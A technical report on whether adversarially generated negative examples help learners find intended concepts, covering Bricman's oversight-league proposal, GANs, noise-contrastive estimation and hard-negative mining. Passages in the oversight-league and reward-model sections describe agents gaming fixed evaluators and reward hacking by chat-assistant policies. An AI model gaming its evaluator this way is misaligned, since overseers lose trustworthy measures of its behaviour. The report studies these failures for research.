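# Whether adversarially generated negative examples help learners find the intended concept

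## The question, and what would count as an answer

Many machine-learning systems learn a concept from positive examples, which fall under the concept, and negative examples, which do not. If the negative examples are too easy, the system soon gets them all right and stops improving. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *When Hard Negatives Hurt* that a search model without challenging negative examples receives almost no training signal and learns to make only coarse distinctions. One remedy is to have a second system produce the negative examples and to train it to fool the first. The second system improves along with the learner, so the supply of difficult examples does not run out. It is less clear whether the learner arrives at the intended concept, meaning the distinction its designer wanted it to learn, or at some other rule that fits the same examples.

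In 2022, Paul Bricman raised a demanding version of this problem when he proposed a training scheme called an oversight league. The scheme pairs an agent with an evaluator that scores the agent's actions. Bricman assumed that nobody will write down human values exactly before very capable AI arrives, and that a capable enough agent can game any fixed evaluator. Human judges also cannot improve at an arbitrary rate. The evaluator therefore has to improve at least as fast as the agent, and most of that improvement is supposed to come from competing with the agent. The evaluator trains against the agent's latest tricks, a mixture of its older ones, and possibly tricks that the agent would only find a few updates later. In a further exercise, an optimiser searches for the input that the evaluator rates highest, and the evaluator then receives that input as a negative example.

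The evaluator learns about human wishes mainly from a fixed set of good behaviours or outcomes that people specify at the start. Only the bad examples grow in number and subtlety. Critics of the proposal focused on this. One asked what ties the property the evaluator selects for to what people actually want, since the scheme might just as well produce an agent that excels at something easy to measure, such as getting people to press a Like button. Another objected that the process could arrive at many different results, all consistent with the initial examples, and that Bricman had given no reason to expect the right one.

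Bricman was unsure too. The evidence came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network makes images and another learns to tell them from real ones. GAN images are far closer to real images than to random noise, even though nobody can write down what makes an image realistic, and Bricman counted that in favour of the scheme. The images still had artifacts, which counted against it. Bricman did not know how GANs compared with models trained on the good examples alone. That comparison would help show whether the adversary contributes anything.

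### Why the examples may not settle the matter

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the critics' objection with a toy experiment. A small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. At least three rules fit this data: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed.

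Now suppose that an adversary supplies the moons. It would put a moon in the top right corner to fool a network that relies on location. Counting pixels would still work until the adversary drew a bigger moon. Each successful trick eliminates a wrong rule, and shape may be the rule that remains. This is the best argument for adversarial examples. But if the adversary draws its big moons with a blunter brush than the one used for the stars, the network can tell them apart by brush strokes without learning shape.

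*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem. It calls a training procedure underspecified if the procedure could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Some of these predictors may have learned the right thing, but nothing in the procedure selects for them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues retrained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The retrained models matched each other on ordinary tests but performed differently on tests designed to probe what they had learned. A good negative example narrows the set of acceptable predictors, and the critics doubted that an adversary would narrow it towards the intended concept.

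### Terms

Research fields use different names for the various kinds of example. The table defines the terms used in this report and illustrates them with a cashier who is learning to recognise genuine banknotes.

| Term | Meaning | The cashier's case |
|---|---|---|
| Positive example | An instance labelled as falling under the concept | A note from the central bank |
| Negative example | An instance labelled as falling outside it | A forgery |
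| Hard negative | A negative that the current learner scores almost as high as a positive | A forgery that the cashier very nearly accepts |
| Mined negative | A hard negative picked from existing data because the learner scores it high | The most convincing forgery in a police drawer of old seizures |
| Adversarial negative | A negative from a process optimised to fool the current learner | A new forgery by someone who has watched which notes the cashier refuses |
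| Mislabelled negative | An item labelled negative that in fact falls under the concept | A genuine note that slipped into the police drawer |
| Hard positive | A true positive that looks changed on the surface | A genuine note that went through the wash |
| Shortcut | A simple rule that works on the training data but is not the intended concept | "Crisp notes are genuine" |
| Source cue | A trace of how a negative was made that gives it away without the concept | The smell of the forger's solvent |
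| Output artifact | A visible or measurable flaw in what a generator produces | The same smudge on every note from one press |

Mining is especially prone to mislabelled negatives, often called false negatives. Zhang and colleagues point out that as a search model improves, the supposedly wrong documents it scores highest are increasingly often relevant documents that nobody had labelled, and training on them teaches the model to score good answers lower.

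Source cues have a long history outside computing. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. One of Bricman's critics, making a different point, invented an evaluator with much the same weakness. Almost any agent can game this very crude evaluator, but one particular powerful agent can't, because the evaluator recognises that agent's source code. It can therefore resist that agent even though it has no information about good behaviour.

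A learner may not use a source cue even when one is present. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) examined machine-written training material for language models. A classifier could detect a real statistical trace of which items were authentic, but the training experiment showed no measurable difference in how far models relied on that trace. A detectable trace is a reason to run a further experiment, in which the researcher alters the trace and sees whether the learner's behaviour changes.

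### What a discriminator measures

A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into samples such as images, and a discriminator, which outputs the probability that a given sample is real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to better distinguish real samples from generated ones and updating the generator to produce samples that the discriminator is more likely to call real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014), which introduced the method, compares the pair to counterfeiters and police. People who build a GAN usually want the generator, and in the ideal case the discriminator ends up unable to tell the two kinds of sample apart. An oversight league needs an accurate evaluator, so a GAN's good pictures are only indirect evidence that the league would work.

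The closest relative of Bricman's evaluator in current practice is the reward model, a learned scorer that stands in for human judgement when developers train a chat assistant. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Developers then train the assistant, or policy, to write answers that score well. During this training, its answers become less like the ones people compared. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes how this leaves reward models trained on fixed data open to reward hacking, in which the policy's score rises while its answers get worse by the standard the reward model was meant to capture. Researchers have responded by updating the two models together. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a reward model and a policy that adapt too closely to each other can both settle on shared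 shortcuts unless something outside the loop, such as human preference data, constrains them. Yet the survey also recommends making the relationship adversarial so that the reward model has to keep repairing its blind spots, which is essentially what Bricman hopes for.

A short piece of mathematics shows what such a contest can teach. Write $p_{data}(x)$ for how densely the positives cover an item x, and $p_{neg}(x)$ for how densely the negatives cover it. With equal numbers of each, the discriminator's training objective at x is

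$$p_{data}(x)\,\log D(x) + p_{neg}(x)\,\log(1 - D(x)).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives the best possible discriminator, a result that Goodfellow and colleagues proved for the case where the negatives come from a generator:

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x) + p_{neg}(x)}.$$

If the positives have density 0.4 at some item and the negatives have density 0.1, the output is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If the two densities are equal, the output is 0.5. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the formula as a local comparison of two densities.

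So D measures how an item contrasts with the negatives the learner received, rather than whether it belongs to the concept. If the negatives change so that their density at the item that scored 0.8 rises from 0.1 to 1.6, its score falls to 0.2, even though the item and the positives are unchanged. Conversely, a bad item that is rare among the positives, with a density of 0.01, scores about 0.99 if it is a hundred times rarer among the negatives.

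The formula gives no value where neither collection has any items. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), on GANs, notes that behaviour is undefined at points that training never visits. A real network still returns a number at these points, and an agent seeking high scores has an incentive to find them.

An improving adversary moves $p_{neg}$ closer to $p_{data}$, so the discriminator has to rely on whatever difference is left. In a favourable case, that difference is central to the intended concept, but it could also be an incidental artifact of how the adversary generates negatives.

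### Three checks

A learner can score well against the adversary it trained with by relying on a source cue, so high accuracy there does not show which of these has happened. Three other tests are more informative and recur in the cases that follow.

**Does the learner do better on natural negatives it never saw?** Natural negatives are wrong instances that nobody created to fool this learner. A learner that relies on cues to where the negatives came from will do well on new negatives from the same source but improve little on others.

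In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to write either ordinary questions about short Wikipedia passages or questions that would fool a question-answering model, with a 15-cent bonus for each question that fooled it. They trained three language models on these questions. Compared with training on ordinary questions, training on those that had fooled a model usually improved performance on other adversarial test sets. One of the models, RoBERTa, gained between 6.2 and 9.3 percentage points on three of these sets. On a varied collection of 12 other datasets, training on the adversarial questions usually made the models worse.

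On held-out questions from the original dataset, RoBERTa got 51.0% exactly right after training on ordinary questions and 41.4% after training on questions that had fooled a model. Training on a random sample of all the questions the adversarial writers produced, whether or not they fooled the model, gave 50.6%, so selecting the ones that did seems to have caused much of the drop. The study used difficult questions with correct answers rather than negatives in the strict sense, and people wrote them, so it bears on machine-generated negatives only by analogy. It does show that a gain on adversarial tests can accompany a loss on other tests.

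**Does the learner still accept hard positives?** If every altered item in training is a negative, the learner can spot negatives just by detecting alteration. It will then reject altered positives too, like a cashier who turns away genuine banknotes that have been through the wash. One test is to change a positive in a way that shouldn't matter, such as replacing a word in a correct image caption with a synonym, and check whether the score drops. D'Amour and colleagues call tests on matched sets of this kind contrastive evaluations, which can reveal a fault that an average over a whole test set would hide.

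**Does the learner hold up against a new adversary?** A learner may have patched each flaw that its training adversary found and still have the underlying weakness. Earlier researchers had found that KataGo, a superhuman Go program, would lose to an otherwise weak opponent that let it build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put KataGo through nine rounds of training, each against an adversary that had learned to beat the previous version. The final program beat all the adversaries it had trained against, losing only a few per cent of games. The researchers then trained a new adversary from an early starting point, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. The new adversary won 81% of games at a moderate search setting, again by capturing a ring.

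People can easily learn to see the danger in these rings, and variations between them make little difference to a human player, but each variation was partly a new problem for the program. Go is also a favourable setting for the method, because the rules decide who has won and so no example is mislabelled. The defence helped somewhat, since the new adversary became less effective when the program searched further ahead.

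The last two checks need to be read together, because a learner can resist fresh adversaries simply by rejecting more examples. All three checks also need a comparison with the same learner trained on ordinary negatives or, to answer Bricman's question, with a model trained only on positives. Even then, one training run is weak evidence, because D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that one model may pass while another that differs only in its random seed fails.

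## Estimating a distribution by telling data from noise

In one simple setting, the best negatives can be determined mathematically. Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) fits a probability distribution to data by training a classifier to separate the data from artificial samples, called noise, and then calculating the distribution from the classifier's output. The noise samples are the negatives, and the user chooses how to generate them. Because the goal is to estimate the distribution's parameters, statisticians can work out how large the error will be for a given kind of noise.

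### How a classifier yields a density

*Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) proposed the method for models that are easy to write down but hard to turn into probabilities. Such a model gives each item x a positive number φ(x), which is larger for more likely items. The probability density is φ(x) divided by the normalising constant Z, which is the total of φ over all possible items. For images, no computer can add up that total because it includes every possible image.

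This is a problem for maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If one treated the unknown scale as just another parameter, maximum likelihood would make it as large as possible whatever the data looked like. NCE doesn't have this problem, because a model that raises its density everywhere will also mistake the noise for data. The method works as follows:

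1. Collect data, and generate ν noise samples per data point from a distribution whose density $p_n$ is known.
2. Build a classifier out of the model density $p_m$, with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ):

$$D(x) = \frac{p_m(x)}{p_m(x) + \nu\,p_n(x)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_m(x)}{\nu\,p_n(x)}\right).$$

3. Adjust the parameters of $p_m$, including its scale, so that the classifier labels data and noise as accurately as possible. The objective is the average of log D over the data plus ν times the average of log(1 − D) over the noise.
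4. Keep $p_m$ as the estimate of the data's density.

The expression inside σ is the classifier's log-odds that x is data. Suppose there is as much noise as data and the classifier gives an item a 0.8 probability of being data. The odds are then 4 to 1, so if the noise has density 0.1 there, the data must have density 0.4. This reverses the earlier discriminator example by using the classifier's output and one density to calculate the other. Direct Discriminative Optimization, a recent method for improving image generators, uses the same identity.

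Gutmann and Hyvärinen gave the full theory in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012). They proved that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the objective has a single maximum, at the true density, as long as the noise covers every region where data can occur. The method fails, for example, if the data are all positive numbers and the noise is all negative numbers. They also proved, under some technical conditions, that the estimates converge to the right parameters if the model family contains the true distribution.

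Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) converges to the same density whether the noise is plain Gaussian or comes from an adversary, as long as the noise covers the data and has a known density. However, one kind of noise may need far more samples than the other. The problem of many different rules fitting the same examples does not arise here, because the model family contains the true density and the noise density is known. If the family did not contain the true density, the model would have errors somewhere, and the choice of noise would influence where.

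### The best noise is not the data

Gutmann and Hyvärinen suggested using noise that resembles the data, because a classifier can separate very different noise without learning much about the data's structure. They also calculated the variance of the estimate when the noise has exactly the same distribution as the data. For a model that is already normalised, this variance is 1 + 1/ν times the theoretical minimum for that amount of data, where ν is the ratio of noise to data. It is twice the minimum with equal amounts of noise and data, and 1.1 times the minimum with ten times as much noise as data. With unlimited noise, the variance no longer depends on which noise is used.

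*The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen, 2022) showed that the ideal noise does not match the data exactly, contrary to a common assumption. The assumption seems natural because the hardest classification problem should teach the most, and a GAN's generator is also trained to match the data.

They fixed the total number of samples, data and noise together, and looked for the noise that minimises the mean squared error of the estimated parameters in large samples. They found no general formula, but they derived one for two limiting cases: when nearly all the samples are noise, and when the noise differs only slightly from the data. For a model with one parameter θ, the best noise density is

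$$p_n^{opt}(x) \propto p_d(x)\,|g(x)|, \qquad g(x) = \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p_\theta(x),$$

where $p_d$ is the density of the data and the derivative is taken at the true θ. The function g is called the Fisher score. It measures how much the log-density at x changes when the parameter changes slightly. If the score at some x is zero, that item is about equally likely under the true parameter and its close neighbours, so it does not help to tell them apart. The best noise is therefore concentrated where data are common and the density is sensitive to the parameter. For models with several parameters, a weighted length of the score vector replaces the absolute value.

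Take a Gaussian with mean zero and unknown variance θ. Its log-density is −½ log(2πθ) − x²/(2θ), and differentiating gives

$$g(x) = \frac{x^2 - \theta}{2\theta^2}.$$

The best noise density is therefore proportional to the data density times |x² − θ|. For a true variance of 1, it compares with the data as follows:

| x | Data density | \|x² − 1\| | Best noise density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 1 | 0.412 |
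| 1 | 0.242 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.73 | 0.089 | 2 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 8 | 0.037 |

The density of the best noise has a hump in the middle and one on each side, and it is zero at x = 1 and x = −1. A Gaussian slightly wider than the data's is lower in the middle and higher in the tails, and the two Gaussian curves cross near these points. Half of the best noise lies more than one standard deviation from the mean, compared with 32% of the data.

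Chehab and colleagues also looked for the best Gaussian noise, using equal amounts of noise and data. Its variance is 3.84 times that of the data, making it about twice as wide. When the unknown parameter is the mean, the best Gaussian noise is centred a fixed distance from the data, and either side works equally well. To estimate a very weak positive correlation between two variables, the variables should be negatively correlated in the noise.

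These results show that a negative example can be very hard to classify without being informative. If the noise has the same distribution as the data, the best classifier outputs 50% everywhere, so every noise sample is as hard as possible. But the samples near 1 and −1 contribute almost nothing to an estimate of the variance.

In a longer version of the work, *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvarinen concluded that the best noise is hard to sample from and may be only modestly more efficient than noise that matches the data. Computing it also requires knowing the distribution being estimated. They found that matching the data is optimal in one case, when only the normalising constant is unknown. Changing that constant shifts the log-density equally everywhere, so the score has the same size at every x and the formula returns the data distribution.

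The numerical examples all use Gaussians with one unknown parameter, and the theory assumes large samples and a model family that contains the true distribution. The results measure how precisely a learner estimates the parameters of a model whose form is already correct. They can't show whether a neural network would learn a shortcut, because the setting contains no shortcuts.

### When the noise is too easy

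Noise that is too close to the data makes estimates modestly less precise, but noise that is too far from it can make the method useless in practice. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, called the latter the density-chasm problem. They measured the gap between data and noise by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of the two densities over the data, and found that estimates usually became poor above about 20 nats. At 20 nats, the data density at a typical data point is roughly 500 million times the noise density.

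The cause is the classifier's loss. With equal amounts of data and noise, a data point to which the classifier assigns density ratio r adds log(1 + 1/r) to the loss. Suppose the true ratio is a billion and the classifier's estimate is a thousand. The classifier then gives the point a 99.9% probability of being data, and correcting the millionfold error in the density would reduce the loss on that point by only about 0.001. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022) describes the same problem as a loss function that becomes flat around its optimum because many different boundaries separate data from noise about equally well.

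Adding data reduces the estimation error very slowly. Rhodes and colleagues tried to estimate the ratio between the densities of two Gaussians, one with a standard deviation of one millionth and the other with a standard deviation of 1. Their classifier had the right form and only one parameter to learn, but its estimate was still far off with 10,000 samples. Over the range they tested, the number of samples had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly.

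Their solution was to build a series of intermediate datasets by mixing data points with noise points in gradually changing proportions. A classifier then learns to separate each dataset from the next, which is a much harder task than separating data from pure noise. Multiplying the estimated ratios gives the ratio between the two ends, because the intermediate densities cancel:

$$\frac{p_0}{p_m} = \frac{p_0}{p_1}\cdot\frac{p_1}{p_2}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}}{p_m}.$$

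Here $p_0$ is the data distribution and $p_m$ the noise distribution. On the Gaussian problem, this telescoping method did better with 100 samples than ordinary estimation did with 100,000.

Rhodes and colleagues also fitted models to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using three kinds of noise. The table gives one of their estimates of how many bits per pixel each model needs to encode the images; lower is better.

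| Noise | Noise distribution alone | Ordinary NCE | Telescoping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1.35 |
| Gaussian copula, a more flexible fit to the pixels | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.22 |
| Neural density model | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

With Gaussian noise, ordinary NCE learned essentially nothing that the noise distribution didn't already capture. It improved on the noise only when the noise came from a strong neural model. Telescoping worked with all three noise distributions and needed no adversary, because a fixed recipe produced the intermediate examples. So this experiment supports using negatives of graded difficulty, and an adversary is one way to supply them.

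### Likelihood training and the model's own samples

Another way to keep the noise challenging is to take it from the model itself. In 2010, Gutmann and Hyvärinen fitted a model, used it as the noise distribution for the next round, and repeated the process. In their simulations, this was more accurate than using fixed noise. At the start of each round, the noise has every property that the model has captured, so the classifier can improve only by using properties that the model hasn't captured.

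In the limit, this becomes maximum likelihood. The log-density of a model with normalising constant Z(θ) is

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log\varphi_\theta(x) - \log Z(\theta), \qquad Z(\theta) = \int \varphi_\theta(x)\,dx.$$

To find out how the likelihood changes with the parameters, one has to differentiate log Z. Since ∇φ = φ ∇log φ,

$$\nabla\log Z = \frac{1}{Z}\int \nabla\varphi_\theta(x)\,dx = \int \frac{\varphi_\theta(x)}{Z}\,\nabla\log\varphi_\theta(x)\,dx.$$

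The fraction φ/Z is the model's own density, so the integral is an average over samples from the model. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{data}\!\left[\nabla\log\varphi_\theta(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{model}\!\left[\nabla\log\varphi_\theta(x)\right].$$

Each step raises the model's score on the data and lowers it on the model's own samples. For the Gaussian with unknown variance θ, log φ is −x²/(2θ) and its derivative with respect to θ is x²/(2θ²), so the gradient is the average of x² in the data minus the average of x² in the model's samples, divided by 2θ². If the data have variance 1 and the model has variance 4, the gradient is (1 − 4)/32, which is negative, so the model's variance shrinks. It stops changing when the two averages match.

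A model trained only on positives can therefore generate its own negatives, and it needs them. In the Gaussian example, the gradient would always be positive without the second term, so the variance would grow without limit.

These negatives resemble the top-rated inputs that Bricman's evaluator receives as negative examples. But maximum likelihood training samples negatives in proportion to their probability under the model, instead of always taking the highest-rated item. If the model rates a good item correctly, the item appears equally often among the positives and the negatives, and the two effects cancel. Bricman's exercise lacks this balance, so it could lower the score of an input that was correctly rated highest.

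Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, made the link to NCE exact. Suppose the noise distribution is a copy of the model, frozen before each training step, with as many noise samples as data points. The model and noise then have equal densities everywhere at the start of the step, so the classifier's output D is ½ for every item. Differentiating the NCE objective at that point gives ½∇log $p_m$ averaged over the data, minus the same quantity averaged over the noise, which is half the likelihood gradient. Training therefore moves the model in the right direction on average even though the classifier is at chance before every step, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't indicate how much the model is learning.

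Gutmann and colleagues extended the result to models with an unknown normalising constant, where it holds once the estimate of that constant is right. They also noted that drawing fresh samples from such a model at every step usually takes far too much computation, which is the main practical obstacle.

### Why negatives from the model can help anyway

When the list of possible answers is finite, a sum over them replaces the integral, and a computer can calculate it exactly. This calculation is slow when the list is long, as in entity linking, where a program must match a phrase in a text to one of many thousands of encyclopaedia entries. Programmers therefore often compare the right answer with a small sample of wrong ones, using a loss known in research on image features as InfoNCE.

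Zhang and Stratos (2021), in *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation*, asked how much this shortcut changes the direction of training. They defined the bias as the difference between the gradient of the full loss and the average gradient of the sampled loss. Uniformly random negatives estimate the full sum poorly because they are usually answers to which the model already assigns very low probability. Negatives drawn from the model are the answers that contribute most to the sum. Zhang and Stratos proved that the bias is zero when the model matches the true distribution and the negatives are independent samples from the model.

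They then trained a small network to reproduce a distribution over 1,000 labels, with most of the probability on a few labels, and compared sampled losses that used four negatives. With negatives from the model, the sampled loss closely followed the full loss, and the bias shrank towards zero as the model improved. With random negatives, the task became trivial and the sampled loss soon fell to almost zero, but the bias remained.

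Once a model has learned the data distribution, its samples have the same distribution as the data. Chehab and colleagues had shown that such noise is not optimal, which is compatible with Zhang and Stratos's finding because the two results concern different quantities. Zhang and Stratos measured whether the sampled gradient is right on average. Chehab and colleagues measured how much the final estimate varies from one random sample to another, in a version of NCE that corrects for the noise density and so reaches the right answer with any noise that covers the data. A gradient can be right on average and still vary more than necessary, as Chehab and colleagues note in the 2023 paper. They still expect noise that targets the data distribution to be close to the best choice in practice.

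Zhang and Stratos also have evidence from outside the idealised setting. They proved that an adversary trying to maximise the sampled loss by choosing among existing wrong answers should pick the ones that the model scores highest, which is how negatives are usually mined. They tested a randomised version of this method on entity linking in fictional worlds such as *Star Wars*. They trained programs on eight worlds and tested them on others, where the wrong entries were natural negatives that the programs had never seen. They measured how often the right entry was among a program's top 64 candidates. For a standard program, mined negatives raised this from 81.8% to 84.9%. For a stronger one, the figure was 87.6% with random negatives, 88.7% with mined ones and 89.6% with an equal mixture.

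Training with mined negatives may also have made the programs rely less on matching words. One passage mentioned the "destruction" of a city called Mournhold. The program trained on random negatives suggested people, institutions and devices whose names appeared nearby in the text. The one trained with mined negatives suggested several battles and disasters, including the right one, the Sack of Mournhold. The largest group of improved cases consisted of phrases that shared few words with the title of the right entry. Zhang and Stratos suggest that matching words is enough to reject a random entry but not a mined one. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the overlap in the training examples.

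## What a GAN's discriminator learns

In noise-contrastive estimation, a classifier that performs at chance can still yield an accurate density for the data, because the user knows the noise density and can combine it with the classifier's output. A GAN's generator produces samples without a formula for how likely each one was. Anything useful the discriminator learns must therefore be in how it scores or represents items, and the scores become uninformative if the generator succeeds.

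Goodfellow and colleagues showed this by substituting the best possible discriminator into the objective of the game. With $p_g$ for the generator's density, the result is

$$C(G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{data}\,\|\,p_g).$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. The generator tries to make C as small as possible. If it is flexible enough, it can do this only by copying the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator then outputs ½ for every real or generated item. As Chen, Zhai and Houlsby (2018) point out in *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting*, such a discriminator doesn't need to retain any meaningful features of images to be optimal.

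Real GANs usually stop well short of this point. *ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020) cites accuracies of around 97% for networks that tell machine-written articles or summaries from human ones. The practical question is therefore what a discriminator learns from an imperfect generator. Researchers have measured this most directly in image classification.

### Classifying real images with the help of generated ones

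In semi-supervised learning, a classifier trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, gave a classifier for K kinds of image one extra class, "generated", so that it could also serve as a GAN's discriminator. Training maximises the sum of three averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{labelled}\log P(y\,|\,x, y\le K) + \mathbb{E}_{unlabelled}\log P(y\le K\,|\,x) + \mathbb{E}_{generated}\log P(K{+}1\,|\,x).$$

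The first term rewards putting a labelled image into its correct class. The second rewards putting an unlabelled real image into any of the K real classes, and the third rewards putting a generated image into the extra class. The last two terms together are the ordinary discriminator objective.

In this setting, the designer wants the classifier to tell a handwritten 4 from a 9, whereas the generator is trained only to make images that pass as real. The classifier's error rate on new real images then shows whether the generated negatives helped it learn the intended concept.

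Salimans and colleagues compared two techniques. In feature matching, the generator learns to produce images that give the same average activations as real images in one of the discriminator's hidden layers. In minibatch discrimination, the discriminator can compare each image with others in the same batch, which helps it detect a generator that keeps producing near-copies. Paid annotators distinguished the handwritten digits made with minibatch discrimination from real ones only 52.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The digits from feature matching were easy to recognise as fake. Yet feature matching produced a strong classifier. Salimans and colleagues wrote that minibatch discrimination "does not work at all" for this purpose, and they could not fully explain the difference.

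### Why better fakes can teach less

*Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2017) presents two propositions, one about a perfect generator and the other about a deliberately imperfect one.

**A perfect generator does not help the classifier.** The classifier computes a score for each class, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. The score of the "generated" class is fixed at 0, so its exponential is always 1. Suppose a classifier gets every labelled image right but does badly on new ones, and its exponentials for "cat" and "dog" on some image are 6 and 2. A flexible enough network can rescale them to 0.75 and 0.25, and do the same for every other image, so that the exponentials of the real classes always add up to 1. This preserves the preference for "cat" over "dog" and makes the probability of "generated"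 1/(1 + 1) = ½, which is the best possible answer when generated and real images have the same distribution. The rescaled classifier therefore maximises the full objective while still doing badly on new images, and neither the generated images nor the unlabelled ones rule it out.

**A generator that fills the gaps between classes can force a classifier to learn correct boundaries.** Dai and colleagues define a complement generator as one whose samples cover the space between and around the classes but avoid the regions where real examples are common. This space is the classifier's feature space, which represents each image by the numbers the network computes just before scoring it. Each class score is a weighted sum of these numbers.

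Suppose that cats form one cluster in this space and dogs another, with generated images filling the gap. Assume also that:

- each cluster contains at least one labelled image, which the classifier gets right;
- every real image has a positive score for at least one real class;
- no real class has a positive score anywhere in the gap, because "generated", with its score of 0, has to win there.

The classifier must classify an unlabelled dog correctly. If it mistook the dog for a cat, "cat" would be the dog's highest score and therefore positive, say 1. The "cat" score is also positive at a labelled cat, say 2. The "cat" score is a weighted sum, so it changes at a constant rate along the straight line between the two images. It would be 1.5 halfway and positive everywhere in between. But the line crosses the gap, where the "cat" score can't be positive, which is a contradiction.

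In this argument, the generated images are useful because they lie between the two classes and prevent the "cat" region from extending into the dogs. They don't have to resemble cats or dogs. If they were perfect copies of cats and dogs, the gap between the classes would be empty and nothing would stop the "cat" region from spreading across it.

By the discriminator formula given earlier, the best probability for the "generated" class is

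$$P(K{+}1\,|\,x) = \frac{p_g(x)}{p_{data}(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

Dai and colleagues print this formula with $p_{data}$ in the numerator, which makes it the probability that x is real. Their discussion uses the correct version, in which the discriminator classifies real images as fake where the generator's samples are denser than the data. They found that feature matching sometimes causes this problem because some of its samples fall among the real data. Its samples can also vary too little, which leaves some gaps between classes unfilled.

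### How much the deliberately bad generator helped

Dai and colleagues added terms to feature matching to correct these faults. One makes the generator's samples more varied. Another penalises samples that look too much like real data, as measured by PixelCNN++, a separate model that estimates how probable an image is. In some versions, a third term trains the classifier to assign each unlabelled image to one class with high confidence.

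The table shows errors on test images from MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed digits against varied backgrounds), and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). The first column of results is for the original feature matching method, and the second is for Dai and colleagues' version, with some improvements to training.

| Dataset and number of labels | Original feature matching | Improved feature matching | Dai and colleagues' method |
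|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 93 errors in 10,000 | 85 errors | 79.5 errors |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 8.11% | 6.83% | 4.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 18.63% | 16.14% | 14.41% |

The method clearly worked, but the gains are weaker evidence for "bad" samples than the paper's title suggests. On SVHN, a term that encourages variety reduced the error from 6.83% to 4.63% by itself. On CIFAR-10, a similar term produced the whole improvement over the second column, and Dai and colleagues did not test the penalty on realistic samples there. Adding that penalty on SVHN reduced the error only from 4.25% to 4.19%. They expected this because few of the generated images were realistic.

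On MNIST, where feature matching often produced realistic digits, the penalty reduced the average number of errors from 85.0 to 79.5. The number fell as the penalty covered more of the realistic samples. But the results varied by about ten errors from run to run, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

*How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (Liu and Xiang, 2020) challenges the theory by proving that the first proposition holds for every generator, perfect or not. The proof is the same except that the exponentials for the real classes add up to $p_{data}(x)/p_g(x)$ instead of 1. The proposition therefore gives no reason to prefer a bad generator. It also implies that the training objective alone can't guarantee good classification if the network is flexible enough. The second proposition's result comes from additional assumptions about how the network arranges images in feature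 space.

Liu and Xiang also argue that generated images don't need to fill the whole gap. One generated image on the line between the mistaken dog and a labelled cat is enough to rule out the dog. An ordinary, imperfect generator may well produce such an image, even if most of its samples overlap with real data.

Their version requires a labelled example in every separate cluster of real data. They illustrated this with three discs of points, two of them in the same class. When one of those two had no labelled point, its assigned class varied between training runs. Negatives can mark the edge of a cluster, but a label is needed to determine its class. Bricman's critics had a similar worry about initial examples that were consistent with many outcomes.

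### When a good generator does better

*Semi-supervised learning based on generative adversarial network* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared Dai and colleagues' method with Triple GAN, which is designed to produce both a good classifier and a good generator. In Triple GAN, the generator produces an image for a given label, the classifier produces a label for a given image, and a separate discriminator distinguishes genuine image-label pairs from fake ones. The two methods used the same classifier and generator architectures. The table gives their accuracy on real test images.

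| Dataset | Labels | Bad GAN | Triple GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 68.1% | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 50 | 96.2% | 98.7% |
| MNIST | 100 | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| SVHN | 500 | 94.2% | 94.7% |
| SVHN | 2,000 | 95.5% | 95.4% |
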